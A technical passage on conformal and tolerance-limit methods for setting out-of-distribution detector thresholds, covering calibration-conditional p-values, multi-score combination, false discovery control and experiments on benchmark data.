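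Much of this calculation is older than machine learning. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a paper on how many observations are needed to set tolerance limits. An upper tolerance limit is a number that, with a stated confidence, exceeds at least a stated share of a population. In out-of-distribution detection, the network reduces each photograph to a single score, and the detector's threshold is an upper tolerance limit for the scores of ordinary inputs. Vovk describes the split conformal method as Wilks's method applied to calibration scores. Classical statisticians also had separate names for regions whose coverage is right on average and regions whose coverage is right with a stated confidence, which correspond to the marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees.

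The rule reappeared in Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits the rate of the more serious of two errors and then minimizes the rate of the other. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, hold out examples of the class they want to protect, sort their scores and choose the threshold by the binomial sum. When the protected class is the in-distribution inputs, this is the rule just described. Both methods choose the threshold without examples of the other class. The main difference is that an ordinary classifier has such examples to train on, whereas an OOD detector may have none.

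The first simulation by Tong and colleagues shows why the rule is necessary. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, drawn with equal probability from two overlapping normal distributions. For each data set they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed error on the protected class at or below 5%. The true error was above 5% for about half of the data sets. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed error over five parts of the data, did no better. With the binomial rule at $\delta = 5\%$, the true error stayed below 5% for at least 95% of the data sets.

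Tong and colleagues also list minimum sample sizes, but two of them are swapped. Their own formula gives 29 examples for $\alpha = 10\%$ with $\delta = 5\%$, and 45 for $\alpha = 5\%$ with $\delta = 10\%$.

The sample-size requirement applies only to the examples that set the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a follow-up on sample sizes, points out that the guarantee holds however little data is used to train the score, though less training data can reduce detection power. When ordinary examples are scarce, using more of them to set the threshold leaves fewer for training. In one of Tong and colleagues' applications, on predicting mass killings by states, the protected class had only 60 cases among 6,365 observations. Holding out half of them leaves 30 for the threshold. At 90% confidence, the lowest error limit that even the most cautious threshold can then guarantee is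 7.4%, so a 5% limit cannot be guaranteed.

### p-values for the calibration set in hand

The binomial rule works for one $\alpha$ that the user fixes in advance. Some procedures for testing many inputs compare each p-value with a cutoff that depends on the other p-values, so they need p-values that are reliable at every level. Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values for this purpose. If $\tilde p(X)$ is the adjusted p-value of an ordinary input $X$, the guarantee is

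$$\Pr\Big[\Pr\big(\tilde p(X) \le t \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \le t \ \text{ for all } t\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set, and the inner one is over the draw of the new input. The adjusted p-values are therefore valid at all levels at once for at least a share $1-\delta$ of users.

The construction starts with $n$ independent uniform numbers, sorted so that $U_{(1)}$ is the smallest. Choose limits $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that

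$$\Pr\big(U_{(1)} \le b_1, \dots, U_{(n)} \le b_n\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The adjustment function then takes the ordinary conformal p-value, which is always a multiple of $1/(n+1)$, and replaces $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. It leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged.

The proof again uses the tail probabilities $r_i$, where $r_i$ is the true probability that an ordinary input scores above the $i$-th highest calibration score. With continuous scores, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ have the same joint distribution as the sorted uniform numbers, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $r_i$ is at most $b_i$. Suppose this holds for the calibration set. A new input's unadjusted p-value is at most $i/(n+1)$ exactly when the input scores above the $i$-th highest calibration score. An ordinary input does so with probability $r_i$, which is at most $b_i$. So for every $i$, an ordinary input's adjusted p-value is at most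 $b_i$ with probability at most $b_i$.

Any valid sequence of limits will do, and Bates and colleagues compare four.

The Simes adjustment comes from a generalization of an inequality used in multiple testing. Its limits are

$$b_i = 1 - \left[\delta \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{n+1-i-j}{n-j}\right]^{1/k},$$

with $k = n/2$ in their work. It keeps the limits for small p-values low by giving up on large ones. Most p-values above one half become 1, which hardly matters because no detector would flag those inputs anyway.

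The DKWM adjustment, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer, Wolfowitz and Massart, adds the same margin everywhere:

$$b_i = \min\left\{\frac{i}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\; 1\right\}.$$

The smallest of the uniform numbers vary much less than those in the middle, so a margin wide enough for the middle is wider than necessary for the smallest.

The asymptotic adjustment makes the margin proportional to the amount by which each sorted number varies:

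$$b_i = \min\left\{q_i + c_n(\delta)\sqrt{\frac{q_i(1-q_i)}{n}},\; 1\right\}, \qquad q_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

The multiplier $c_n(\delta)$ grows very slowly with $n$ and is about 2.99 for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$. This version is valid only in the limit of large calibration sets, so its guarantee is approximate at any finite size.

The Monte Carlo adjustment uses the lower of the Simes limit and a limit of the asymptotic shape at each point, at least for p-values up to one half. A computer draws many sets of uniform random numbers and tunes the multiplier until the combined limits hold in a share $1-\delta$ of the sets. This restores the guarantee for finite samples, up to simulation error. The computation takes a few seconds for 10,000 calibration examples.

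| Adjustment | Smallest p-value (0.001) becomes | p-value of 0.025 becomes | Threshold for 5%: which calibration score | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (marginal) | 0.0010 | 0.025 | 50th-highest | 5.0% |
| Simes | 0.0046 | 0.038 | 33rd-highest | 3.3% |
| DKWM | 0.0397 | 0.064 | 11th-highest | 1.1% |
| Asymptotic | 0.0040 | 0.040 | 33rd-highest | 3.3% |
| Monte Carlo | about 0.0046 | at most 0.038 | 33rd-highest or lower | at least 3.3% |

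*For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, calculated from the formulas. The first Monte Carlo value rests on Bates and colleagues' plot, in which its curve and the Simes curve coincide for small p-values.*

Bates and colleagues write that DKWM would raise the smallest possible p-value above 0.1 in this setting, but their formula gives 0.0397. Even with that lower figure, a detector that used DKWM p-values with 1,000 calibration examples and a level of 1% would never flag anything. The Simes version would still flag inputs that score above the fourth-highest calibration score.

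The order changes for much larger calibration sets. With 100,000 examples and a level of 5%, the average false alarm rate is about 4.8% under the asymptotic adjustment, 4.6% under DKWM and 3.6% under Simes. The Simes limits with $k = n/2$ do not approach the nominal level as the calibration set grows. The Monte Carlo version avoids this because it follows the asymptotic curve wherever that curve is lower.

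### Choosing the threshold afterwards

The same limits also bound the false alarm rate at every possible threshold at once. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ calibration scores are at or above a threshold $\lambda$. Then $\lambda$ is higher than the $(m+1)$-th highest calibration score, so the false alarm rate at $\lambda$ is at most $r_{m+1}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it follows that

$$\text{rate}(\lambda) \le b_{m+1} \quad \text{for every } \lambda,$$

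where $b_{n+1} = 1$. Plotted against the threshold, these limits form a curve that lies above the true false alarm rate everywhere, except for an unlucky share $\delta$ of calibration sets.

The user may therefore look at the calibration scores, or anything else, before choosing a threshold. Someone might start with a low threshold, find that the experts can't review so many flagged pictures, and raise it until 24 of the 1,000 calibration scores remain at or above it. The Simes limits then give 90% confidence that the true false alarm rate is at most 3.8%. Bates and colleagues show such a curve for an isolation forest, a common outlier detector, calibrated on 1,000 simulated points. Low scores are the unusual ones in their paper, and the curve shows that flagging scores below −0.5 probably keeps the false alarm rate under 2.5%.

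A bound for one fixed threshold applies only if the calibration data didn't influence the choice of threshold. If a user tries twenty thresholds and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration set, the 90% confidence no longer applies. The simultaneous band covers any choice of threshold, but it still requires the score to be fixed beforehand, so it doesn't cover a user who picks the best of several networks by their performance on the calibration set.

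### The price in detection power

A stronger guarantee raises the threshold, which can reduce detection power. Bates and colleagues measure this loss by the marginal level that would give the same threshold, because this needs no assumption about the OOD inputs. With 1,000 examples, a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.1$, the marginal detector operates at 5%. The binomial rule for a single fixed threshold uses the 41st-highest score and operates at 4.1%. The Simes p-values, which are valid at every level, operate at 3.3%. The binomial rule is therefore a better choice than the Simes p-values for a user who needs only one threshold and can choose the level in advance.

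The loss shrinks as the calibration set grows, but more slowly than Bates and colleagues state for the asymptotic adjustment. They say the level falls by a relative amount of order $(\log\log n)/n$, which would be about 0.2% for 1,000 examples. Their formula for the limits instead gives a reduction of order $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/n}$, and the reduction in the table is about a third.

With the stronger guarantee, a user misses the OOD inputs that score between the two thresholds, and can't tell from the calibration data how many there will be. If OOD inputs score far above all ordinary ones, the user loses no detections. A later section covers experiments in which Bates and colleagues measured the loss on real data.

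### Independence, and an average that remains

The marginal bound needs only exchangeability, but the Beta distribution and the results derived from it need independent draws. The difference matters in small archives. Suppose someone shuffles 78 photographs, calibrates on 59 of them and uses the highest calibration score as the threshold. The marginal bound holds for a photograph picked at random from the other 19, because it is exchangeable with the calibration photographs. If the draws were independent, the false alarm rate would exceed 5% with a probability of only 4.8%. But here the remaining photographs depend on which ones were used for calibration. With probability 19/78, or 24%, the highest-scoring photograph of all is among the 19. The detector then flags at least that one, so the false alarm rate for a random pick from the 19 is at least 1/19, or 5.3%. In a much larger archive,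 the dependence is weak and the difference mostly disappears.

Dependence within the calibration set matters more in practice. If 590 video frames consist of ten nearly identical frames from each of 59 drives, they count as only 59 examples. According to the table of sample sizes, 590 independent examples are enough for a 1% limit at 99% confidence, but these frames barely support a 5% limit at 95%. Tong and colleagues list the assumption of independent, identically distributed data as a limitation of their method and leave dependent data to future work. In 2012, Vovk left open whether full conformal prediction, which has no separate calibration set, satisfies a similar guarantee.

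A calibration-conditional guarantee is still an average over inputs. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with an error rate of 5% overall, but 10% for men and 0% for women. Similarly, a detector of unusual brain scans could flag 20% of the ordinary scans from one older machine and very few from the others. The remedy is to calibrate separately for each group that the user can identify in advance, and Vovk recommends at least about 100 examples per group. Each group then needs the full sample size from the table above, so ten machines with a 5% limit at 95% confidence require at least 590 independent scans instead of 59.

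## Several scores for one input, and many inputs at once

No single score catches every kind of out-of-distribution input, so a user may want to run several detectors and flag an input whenever any of them flags it. If $K$ detectors each have a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the combined rate can range from $\alpha$, when they all flag the same ordinary inputs, to $K\alpha$, when no two flag the same one. Three detectors at 5% can therefore flag from 5% to 15% of ordinary inputs.

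Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, describes a system that searches for changes to a person's record that would reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. The system rejects any suggestion flagged by at least one of three detectors. Each detector has a conformal threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Ali points out that this limits the false alarms of each detector, but not of the three together. On real census test records with favourable outcomes, the detectors flagged 7.1, 4.4 and 6.4%, so at least one detector must have flagged between 7.1 and 17.9% of the records.

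The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each of the $K$ detectors at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha/K$. These rates add up to at most $\alpha$, so the chance of at least one false alarm on an in-distribution input is also at most $\alpha$, however the detectors depend on one another.

Adding the scores into a single total also leaves only one test, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the example from the first section, OOD inputs raise one normally distributed score by one and lower another by one, so at a false alarm rate of 10% the total catches only 10% of them. A test that flags an input when either p-value is at most 5%, or both are at most 10%, has the same false alarm rate and catches about 26%. When OOD inputs raise both scores by one, the total catches 55% and the p-value test catches 47%. Magesh and colleagues compare these two tests and prefer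 separate p-values when nobody knows how OOD inputs will move the scores.

### Eleven scores under one limit

Their procedure takes any number of scores, with any dependence between them:

1. Compute the $K$ scores of the new input and a conformal p-value for each, using one calibration set.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $\hat Q^{(1)} \le \dots \le \hat Q^{(K)}$.
3. Flag the input if, for at least one $i$,

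$$\hat Q^{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha\, i}{C(K)\,K}, \qquad C(K) = (1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\right).$$

Magesh and colleagues use eleven scores for one of their networks. Five are Mahalanobis distances at different layers, five measure whether correlations between a layer's features fall outside their range in the training data, and one is the energy score. With $K = 11$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the sum in brackets is 3.02 and $C(K)$ is 6.04. The detector flags an input if its smallest p-value is at most 0.0015, or if two are at most 0.0030, or three are at most 0.0045, and so on, up to all eleven being at most 0.0166.

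Dividing by $K$ accounts for eleven chances of a false alarm, as in the Bonferroni correction, and lowers the strictest cut-off from 0.1 to 0.0091. The factor $i$ partly offsets this reduction when several scores agree.

Dividing the cut-offs by the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$ keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit however the scores depend on one another. An example with two scores shows why this is necessary. Without the division, and with $\alpha = 10\%$, the detector would flag an input if one p-value is at most 5% or both are at most 10%. Suppose that for 5% of ordinary inputs the first p-value is below 5% and the second is above 10%, for another 5% the reverse holds, and for a further 5% both lie between 5% and 10%. Each p-value is valid on its own, since it is below 5% for 5% of ordinary inputs and below 10% for 10% of them. Yet the detector flags 15% of ordinary inputs, which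 is $1 + 1/2$ times the intended rate. For eleven scores, the bound without the division is 30%. Dividing the cut-offs by 3.02 brings the bound back to 10% and lowers the strictest cut-off to 0.0030.

The last factor, $1+\epsilon$, allows for having only one calibration set. The true probability of falling below a cut-off may be higher for that set than its average over calibration sets, as the Beta distribution in the previous section shows. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ halves the cut-offs, so the true probabilities can be up to twice their intended averages without exceeding the limit.

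The proof divides each alarm among the scores responsible for it. Let $\ell$ be the largest $i$ that satisfies the condition in step 3. Exactly $\ell$ p-values are then at or below the $\ell$-th cut-off, and each gets a share $1/\ell$ of the alarm. A p-value that lies between cut-offs $j-1$ and $j$ can only take part in alarms with $\ell \ge j$, so its share is at most $1/j$. Adding up the shares gives

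$$\text{rate} \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac1j \Pr(\text{p-value } i \text{ lies between cut-offs } j-1 \text{ and } j).$$

If each probability equals the gap between neighbouring cut-offs, $\alpha/(C(K)K)$, the total is $\alpha/(1+\epsilon)$. The total stays at or below $\alpha$ as long as the probability that any p-value falls below any cut-off is at most $1+\epsilon$ times that cut-off.

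### How many calibration examples the theorem needs

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the false alarm rate for that set is at most $\alpha$. It requires a calibration set large enough that, for every $j$ from 1 to $K$,

$$\Pr\big(\text{Beta}(a_j,\, n+1-a_j) \le (1+\epsilon)\mu_j\big) \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{K^2},$$

where $a_j$ is $(n+1)\alpha j/(C(K)K)$ rounded down and $\mu_j = a_j/(n+1)$. There are $K$ scores with $K$ cut-offs each, so $K^2$ probabilities could turn out too high, and each gets an equal part of $\delta$.

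For eleven scores, $\epsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition requires about 12,000 calibration examples. Magesh and colleagues use 5,000 in their experiments, which is too few to satisfy the condition with $\epsilon = 1$ for any $\delta$ below one. With $\epsilon = 2$, 5,000 examples would give roughly 90% confidence, but the strictest cut-off would fall to 0.0010. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it treats the $K^2$ possible failures as if they never coincided, when the cut-offs for one score tend to fail together. A smaller calibration set may well keep the false alarm rate below $\alpha$, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

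For an input that stands out on a single score, Magesh and colleagues' procedure is stricter than the Bonferroni correction, which they describe as conservative. With the same allowance for the calibration set, Bonferroni would flag an input whose smallest p-value is at most $0.1/22 = 0.0045$, three times their cut-off. Their procedure catches inputs that Bonferroni misses only when four or more scores are moderately unusual and none is extreme.

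The results for a single score suggest a way to combine several scores with less calibration data. A user can compute the eleven p-values from one half of the calibration data, reduce them to a single number, such as the smallest value of $\hat Q^{(i)}K/i$, and treat that number as an ordinary score. The user then sets its threshold on the other half by the binomial rule. Because there is only one test, the user doesn't need to correct for the number of scores or their dependence. For a limit of 10% with 95% confidence, 29 examples in the second half are enough. Haroush and colleagues had earlier reduced all the layers of a network to one score in a similar way. Magesh and colleagues object that this method has only a marginal guarantee and works only for convolutional networks, but neither restriction applies to the general procedure.

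### One calibration set for many inputs

Most detectors compare thousands of inputs with the same calibration set, which makes the p-values dependent even if the inputs are independent. Suppose the calibration set is a single photograph and two new ordinary photographs arrive. A new photograph gets a p-value of 1/2 if it scores higher than the calibration photograph and 1 if it scores lower. The two p-values differ only if the calibration photograph has the middle score of the three, which happens a third of the time, so their correlation is 1/3.

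Bates and colleagues prove that with $n$ calibration examples and a continuous score, the correlation between the p-values of two ordinary inputs is exactly $1/(n+2)$. Transforming the p-values, for instance by taking logarithms, doesn't change this correlation. With 1,000 examples it is only about 0.1%, but any method that adds up evidence over a batch also adds up the correlations between every pair of inputs, and a batch of 3,000 inputs contains about 4.5 million pairs.

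Fisher's combination test is such a method. It tests the hypothesis that a whole batch is ordinary, and can detect many slightly unusual inputs even when none is unusual enough to flag by itself. The test statistic for $m$ inputs is

$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i.$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform, $T$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $2m$ and variance $4m$. At the 5% level, the test rejects the hypothesis when $T$ is in the top 5% of this distribution, which starts about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.

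With conformal p-values, the correlations raise the variance to about $4m(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma = m/n$ is the number of test inputs per calibration example. For $\gamma = 3$ the standard deviation doubles, so the threshold is only 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, and the test rejects 20.5% of ordinary batches instead of 5%. In general, for large calibration sets the rate approaches

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

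where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.64 for $\alpha = 5\%$.

| Test inputs per calibration example | Average rate of false rejections | Rate exceeded by a tenth of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 99.2% |

*Fisher's test at a nominal 5% on batches of ordinary inputs, calculated from the limits that Bates and colleagues derive.*

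The averages hide large differences between users. In the last row, some users' tests reject nearly every ordinary batch, while others reject almost none. Collecting more test inputs makes this worse, because the test becomes more likely to detect that the calibration set is slightly atypical.

Dividing $T$ by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ would correct its spread but would also shrink its mean, and the test would then reject too rarely. Bates and colleagues therefore add a term that restores the mean, and reject when

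$$\frac{T + 2m(\sqrt{1+\gamma} - 1)}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}$$

is in the top 5% of the original chi-square distribution. This gives the right rate on average over calibration sets. Users who want an assurance for their own calibration set can apply Fisher's test to the calibration-conditional p-values from the previous section. Once the calibration set is fixed, these are independent of one another.

### A low false alarm rate with mostly false flags

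Suppose a detector checks a million inputs, of which 0.1% are OOD, with a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection power of 90%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and 1% of the 999,000 ordinary ones, which is 9,990 false alarms. The detector stays within its 1% limit on false alarms, but about 92% of its 10,890 flags are false.

The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that are flagged. A reviewer who works through the flags instead sees the false discovery proportion, the share of flags that are false. Its expected value is the false discovery rate. For a fixed threshold, the false discovery rate depends on how common OOD inputs are and how many of them the detector catches, neither of which the user can learn from the calibration data. Bates and colleagues recommend limiting the false discovery rate when each flag leads to costly follow-up, as in the fraud example, because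 this limits the expected share of that work that is wasted. The false alarm rate is more relevant to customers whose ordinary payments might be stopped.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the whole batch to choose a threshold that keeps the false discovery rate at or below a user-chosen level $\alpha$. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $i\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $i$ smallest p-values. The threshold becomes more lenient as more inputs have small p-values. In a batch with no OOD inputs, every flag is false, so the guarantee limits the probability of flagging any input to at most $\alpha$.

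This works with rare OOD inputs only if the calibration set is large. Suppose the operator of the million-input detector wants a false discovery rate of 10%. With 999 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags inputs with that p-value only if there are at least 10,000 of them. Even if every OOD input scored above the whole calibration set, only about 2,000 inputs would have that p-value, about half of them ordinary, so the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing. With 99,999 calibration examples, 100 inputs scoring above the whole calibration set would be enough.

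### Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure survives the dependence

A flagged ordinary input contributes $1/r$ to the false discovery proportion, where $r$ is the total number of flags, and its p-value is at most $r\alpha/m$. If $r$ were fixed, the average contribution would be at most $(1/r)(r\alpha/m) = \alpha/m$, and all the ordinary inputs together would contribute at most $\alpha$. But $r$ depends on the p-values, and an unfavorable dependence like the one in the two-score example could raise the total by a factor of up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, or about 14 for a million inputs.

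Sharing a calibration set makes the p-values dependent, but in a harmless way. The p-values of all new inputs are higher if the set happens to contain many high scores and lower if it contains few. A small p-value for one ordinary input therefore tends to come with small p-values for other inputs, so $r$ tends to be large and the contribution $1/r$ small.

Bates and colleagues make this precise by proving that conformal p-values have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset. Take any event that remains true when p-values rise, such as "the procedure flags at most ten inputs". Its probability must not fall as the p-value of a given ordinary input rises. The proof assumes a continuous score and ordinary inputs that are independent of each other and of the calibration data. Benjamini and Yekutieli had already shown in 2001 that the procedure works under this kind of dependence.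 It follows that

$$\text{false discovery rate} \le \pi_0\,\alpha,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the share of ordinary inputs in the batch. Magesh and colleagues can't use this result for their eleven p-values, because those also depend on one another through the input itself, in ways that nobody has described.

When half the batch is OOD, the actual false discovery rate is at most half the level $\alpha$ that the user set. Storey's refinement estimates $\pi_0$, the share of ordinary inputs in the batch, by counting large p-values, which mostly belong to ordinary inputs, and raises the level accordingly. This can push the false discovery rate above $\alpha$ when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues prove that the rate stays at or below $\alpha$ for conformal p-values.

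Both guarantees hold on average over calibration sets as well as batches. A company that uses a single calibration set could therefore have a false discovery rate above the guaranteed level in batch after batch. Calibration-conditional p-values again provide the stronger guarantee, but they lose some power.

### The proportion in the batch at hand

Even for a fixed calibration set, a false discovery rate of 10% could mean that a tenth of the flags are false in every batch, or that all of them are false in one batch out of ten. The guarantee also requires the user to choose the level in advance, so someone who starts at 5%, finds too few flags and moves to 10% loses the guarantee.

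Both problems are the subject of work by Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. They compute an upper limit on the actual false discovery proportion that holds at every threshold at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method relies on the fact that, without ties, the joint distribution of the ordinary inputs' p-values depends only on how many calibration examples and ordinary inputs there are. A computer can therefore simulate it without any real data:

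1. Draw $n+m$ uniform random numbers, treat $n$ of them as calibration scores and compute p-values for the other $m$.
2. Record the share of these p-values at or below each threshold $t$.
3. Repeat this many times and find a curve $G(t)$ that lies above the recorded share at every $t$ in at least a share $1-\delta$ of the simulations.

At most $m\,G(t)$ ordinary inputs then have a p-value of $t$ or less, except with probability $\delta$. If the detector flags $R(t)$ inputs at that threshold, the false discovery proportion is at most $m\,G(t)/R(t)$. For example, if $m\,G(t)$ is 30 and the detector flags 120 inputs, at most a quarter of the flags are false. The guarantee holds for any number of simulations, because the calculation adds one infinitely large result to the simulated ones, much as the conformal p-value counts the new input.

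Two refinements tighten the limit on false flags. First, if raising the p-value threshold $t$ makes the detector flag 50 more inputs, it adds at most 50 false flags, so a good limit at a strict threshold also improves the limits at more lenient ones. Second, the number of large p-values gives an upper limit on the number of ordinary inputs, and this upper limit can replace $m$.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, 10% of them outliers, the limit held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90%. Song and colleagues also applied the method to a related task, choosing drug candidates that probably bind to a given target. They simulated an analyst who raises the Benjamini–Hochberg level in steps of five percentage points until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The analyst's final level was lower than the actual false discovery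 proportion, while the simultaneous limit stayed above it.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit that holds at every threshold at once is wider than necessary at any one of them. Their preferred version adapts to thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 but stays constant below 0.01. For the million-input detector, it would allow more than 10,000 false flags even at the strictest threshold, which makes it useless for finding 1,000 OOD inputs. A user who needs very small p-values has to extend the range downwards before looking at the data.

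### Using the time and place of an input

OOD inputs often cluster. For example, attacks on a computer network may come mostly at certain hours, so a moderately unusual connection is more suspicious at those hours. A detector can account for this by dividing each p-value by a weight that is larger for high-risk hours. But if the user learns the weights from the batch, the weighted p-values are no longer exchangeable, and the guarantees above do not apply.

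Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, require exchangeability only within pairs. They match each test input with an ordinary example from a further held-out set, called the mirror set, and divide the p-values of both by the same weight. Call the results $V_j$ for the test input and $\tilde V_j$ for its mirror. If the test input is ordinary, either of the two is equally likely to be the smaller. The number of pairs in which the mirror is the smaller therefore indicates how many ordinary test inputs are the smaller in theirs. For a threshold $t$, the estimated false discovery proportion is

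$$H(t) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \tilde V_j \le t,\ \tilde V_j < V_j\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j : V_j \le t,\ V_j < \tilde V_j\}\big)}.$$

The procedure takes the largest $t$ for which $H(t) \le \alpha$ and flags the test inputs counted in the denominator. Its false discovery rate is at most $\alpha$ for any sample size, if swapping a test input with its mirror would not change the score or the weights. Because of the one in the numerator, the procedure with $\alpha = 5\%$ flags either at least 20 inputs or none.

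The same symmetry lets the user choose between several detectors based on their results on the batch, which would normally invalidate the guarantee. Sun and colleagues first hide which member of each pair is the test input. In pairs that look unusual, they always assign the smaller value to the test position, and in the others they toss a coin to decide which value goes there. They then select the detector that would flag the most inputs on these rearranged values and apply it to the original ones.

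The procedure needs a mirror set as large as the batch, in addition to the calibration set. In an experiment on network traffic, Sun and colleagues had 30,000 ordinary records. The largest batches had 27,000 records, including 1,000 attacks, and needed a mirror set of the same size. This left only 3,000 ordinary records to divide between training and calibration. The procedure still found more attacks than an existing conformal method that used the same kind of classifier but ignored the hour, and the advantage was greatest when attacks were rare.

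The guarantee also requires an ordinary test input to be exchangeable with its mirror, given the hour. If ordinary traffic differs between nine in the morning and three in the afternoon, a mirror drawn at random from the whole day does not meet this condition. Drawing each mirror from the same hour as its test input meets it if traffic within an hour is exchangeable, but the user then needs enough ordinary records for every hour.

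## Experiments on randomly split data, with sound and with faulty calibration sets

Most published tests of conformal OOD detectors shuffle one archive and split it at random, so exchangeability holds by design and the theorems apply. Error rates within the predicted range support the mathematics and the implementation, while rates well outside it probably indicate a mistake in the proof or the code. These tests can't show that a detector will keep its false alarm rate in use, where new data may not be exchangeable with the calibration data.

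These experiments also measure detection power, which the theorems don't cover, and some show what happens when the calibration set is faulty.

### One hundred users with different calibration sets

Bates and colleagues simulated 100 practitioners, each with 1,000 ordinary points for training a detector, another 1,000 for calibrating it, and 100 test sets of 1,000 points. A tenth of each test set were outliers, drawn from the same source as the ordinary points but with more noise. The detector was a one-class support-vector machine, which learns a boundary around ordinary data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then chose which points to flag at a false discovery rate of 10%. Averaging a practitioner's results over the 100 test sets approximates their long-run false discovery rate with that one calibration set.

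The long-run rate, averaged over all practitioners, stayed within 10% with both marginal and calibration-conditional p-values. With marginal p-values, however, more than a tenth of practitioners had a rate above 10%, except when the calibration set was very large. The calibration-conditional p-values, which were set to fail for at most a tenth of calibration sets, kept the rate within 10% for at least 90% of practitioners.

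Bates and colleagues repeated the test on seven tabular data sets with isolation forests. They used half of the ordinary records for training and calibration and drew test sets from the rest, adding outliers to make up a tenth of each test set. The nominal false discovery rate was 0.2.

| Data set | 90th percentile of false discovery rate, marginal | The same, conditional | Mean power, marginal | Mean power, conditional |
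|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Credit card | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| KDDCup99 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 0.754 | 0.684 |
| Mammography | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.059 |
| Digits | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |
| Shuttle | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

The stronger guarantee barely reduces detections on Shuttle, where the outliers are easy to find, but it removes more than three quarters of them on Digits. Much of this loss comes from the small calibration set, which had only about 1,120 records. With a set of this size, the smallest marginal p-value is about 0.0009, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag as few as four of the 746 test inputs. The smallest conditional p-value is about 0.0041, so the procedure has to flag at least roughly fifteen inputs or none. A test set contains about 75 outliers, and an isolation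 forest that finds fewer than half of them will often fall short of fifteen.

Pooling evidence across records recovers much of the power. Bates and colleagues used Fisher's method to test small batches of Digits records at a nominal false discovery rate of 0.1. Mean power was 0.968 with marginal p-values and 0.814 with conditional ones. However, this test only detects that a batch contains outliers and doesn't identify which records they are.

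These results are false discovery rates, so they don't directly give the share of ordinary inputs flagged. A rough calculation from the marginal figures gives 1.2% on Digits and 2.7% on Shuttle, although the false discovery rate was about 20% on both. The detector found many more outliers on Shuttle, so a similar false discovery rate meant more false alarms.

Bates and colleagues note that the test sets from real data overlap. On Digits, each ordinary record outside the training and calibration sets would appear in about 20 of the 100 test sets. The spread in the table therefore comes from repeatedly splitting one dataset, and it may differ from the spread among people who each collect their own data.

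### Image classifiers and benchmark scores

Magesh and colleagues tested their procedure for combining scores on ResNet34 and DenseNet, two standard image classifiers. The ordinary images came from CIFAR-10 in one group of tests and from SVHN, the collection of house numbers, in the other. The measured false alarm rate stayed below the theoretical limit in all four combinations of network and collection, well below it for DenseNet with CIFAR-10 and close to it for ResNet34 with SVHN.

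The detection power comparison used a false alarm rate of 10%. The results over four OOD collections, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, were as follows.

| Score | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Feature correlations, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| All scores, combined by the procedure | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

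The combination's performance varies much less from one OOD collection to another, which is useful when the kind of OOD input isn't known in advance. In ResNet34, the scores from the fourth layer were better at catching house numbers, while the Mahalanobis distances from the second, third and fifth layers were better for the other three collections. A simple majority vote among the scores caught 81.1% of house numbers, compared with 97.1% for the procedure.

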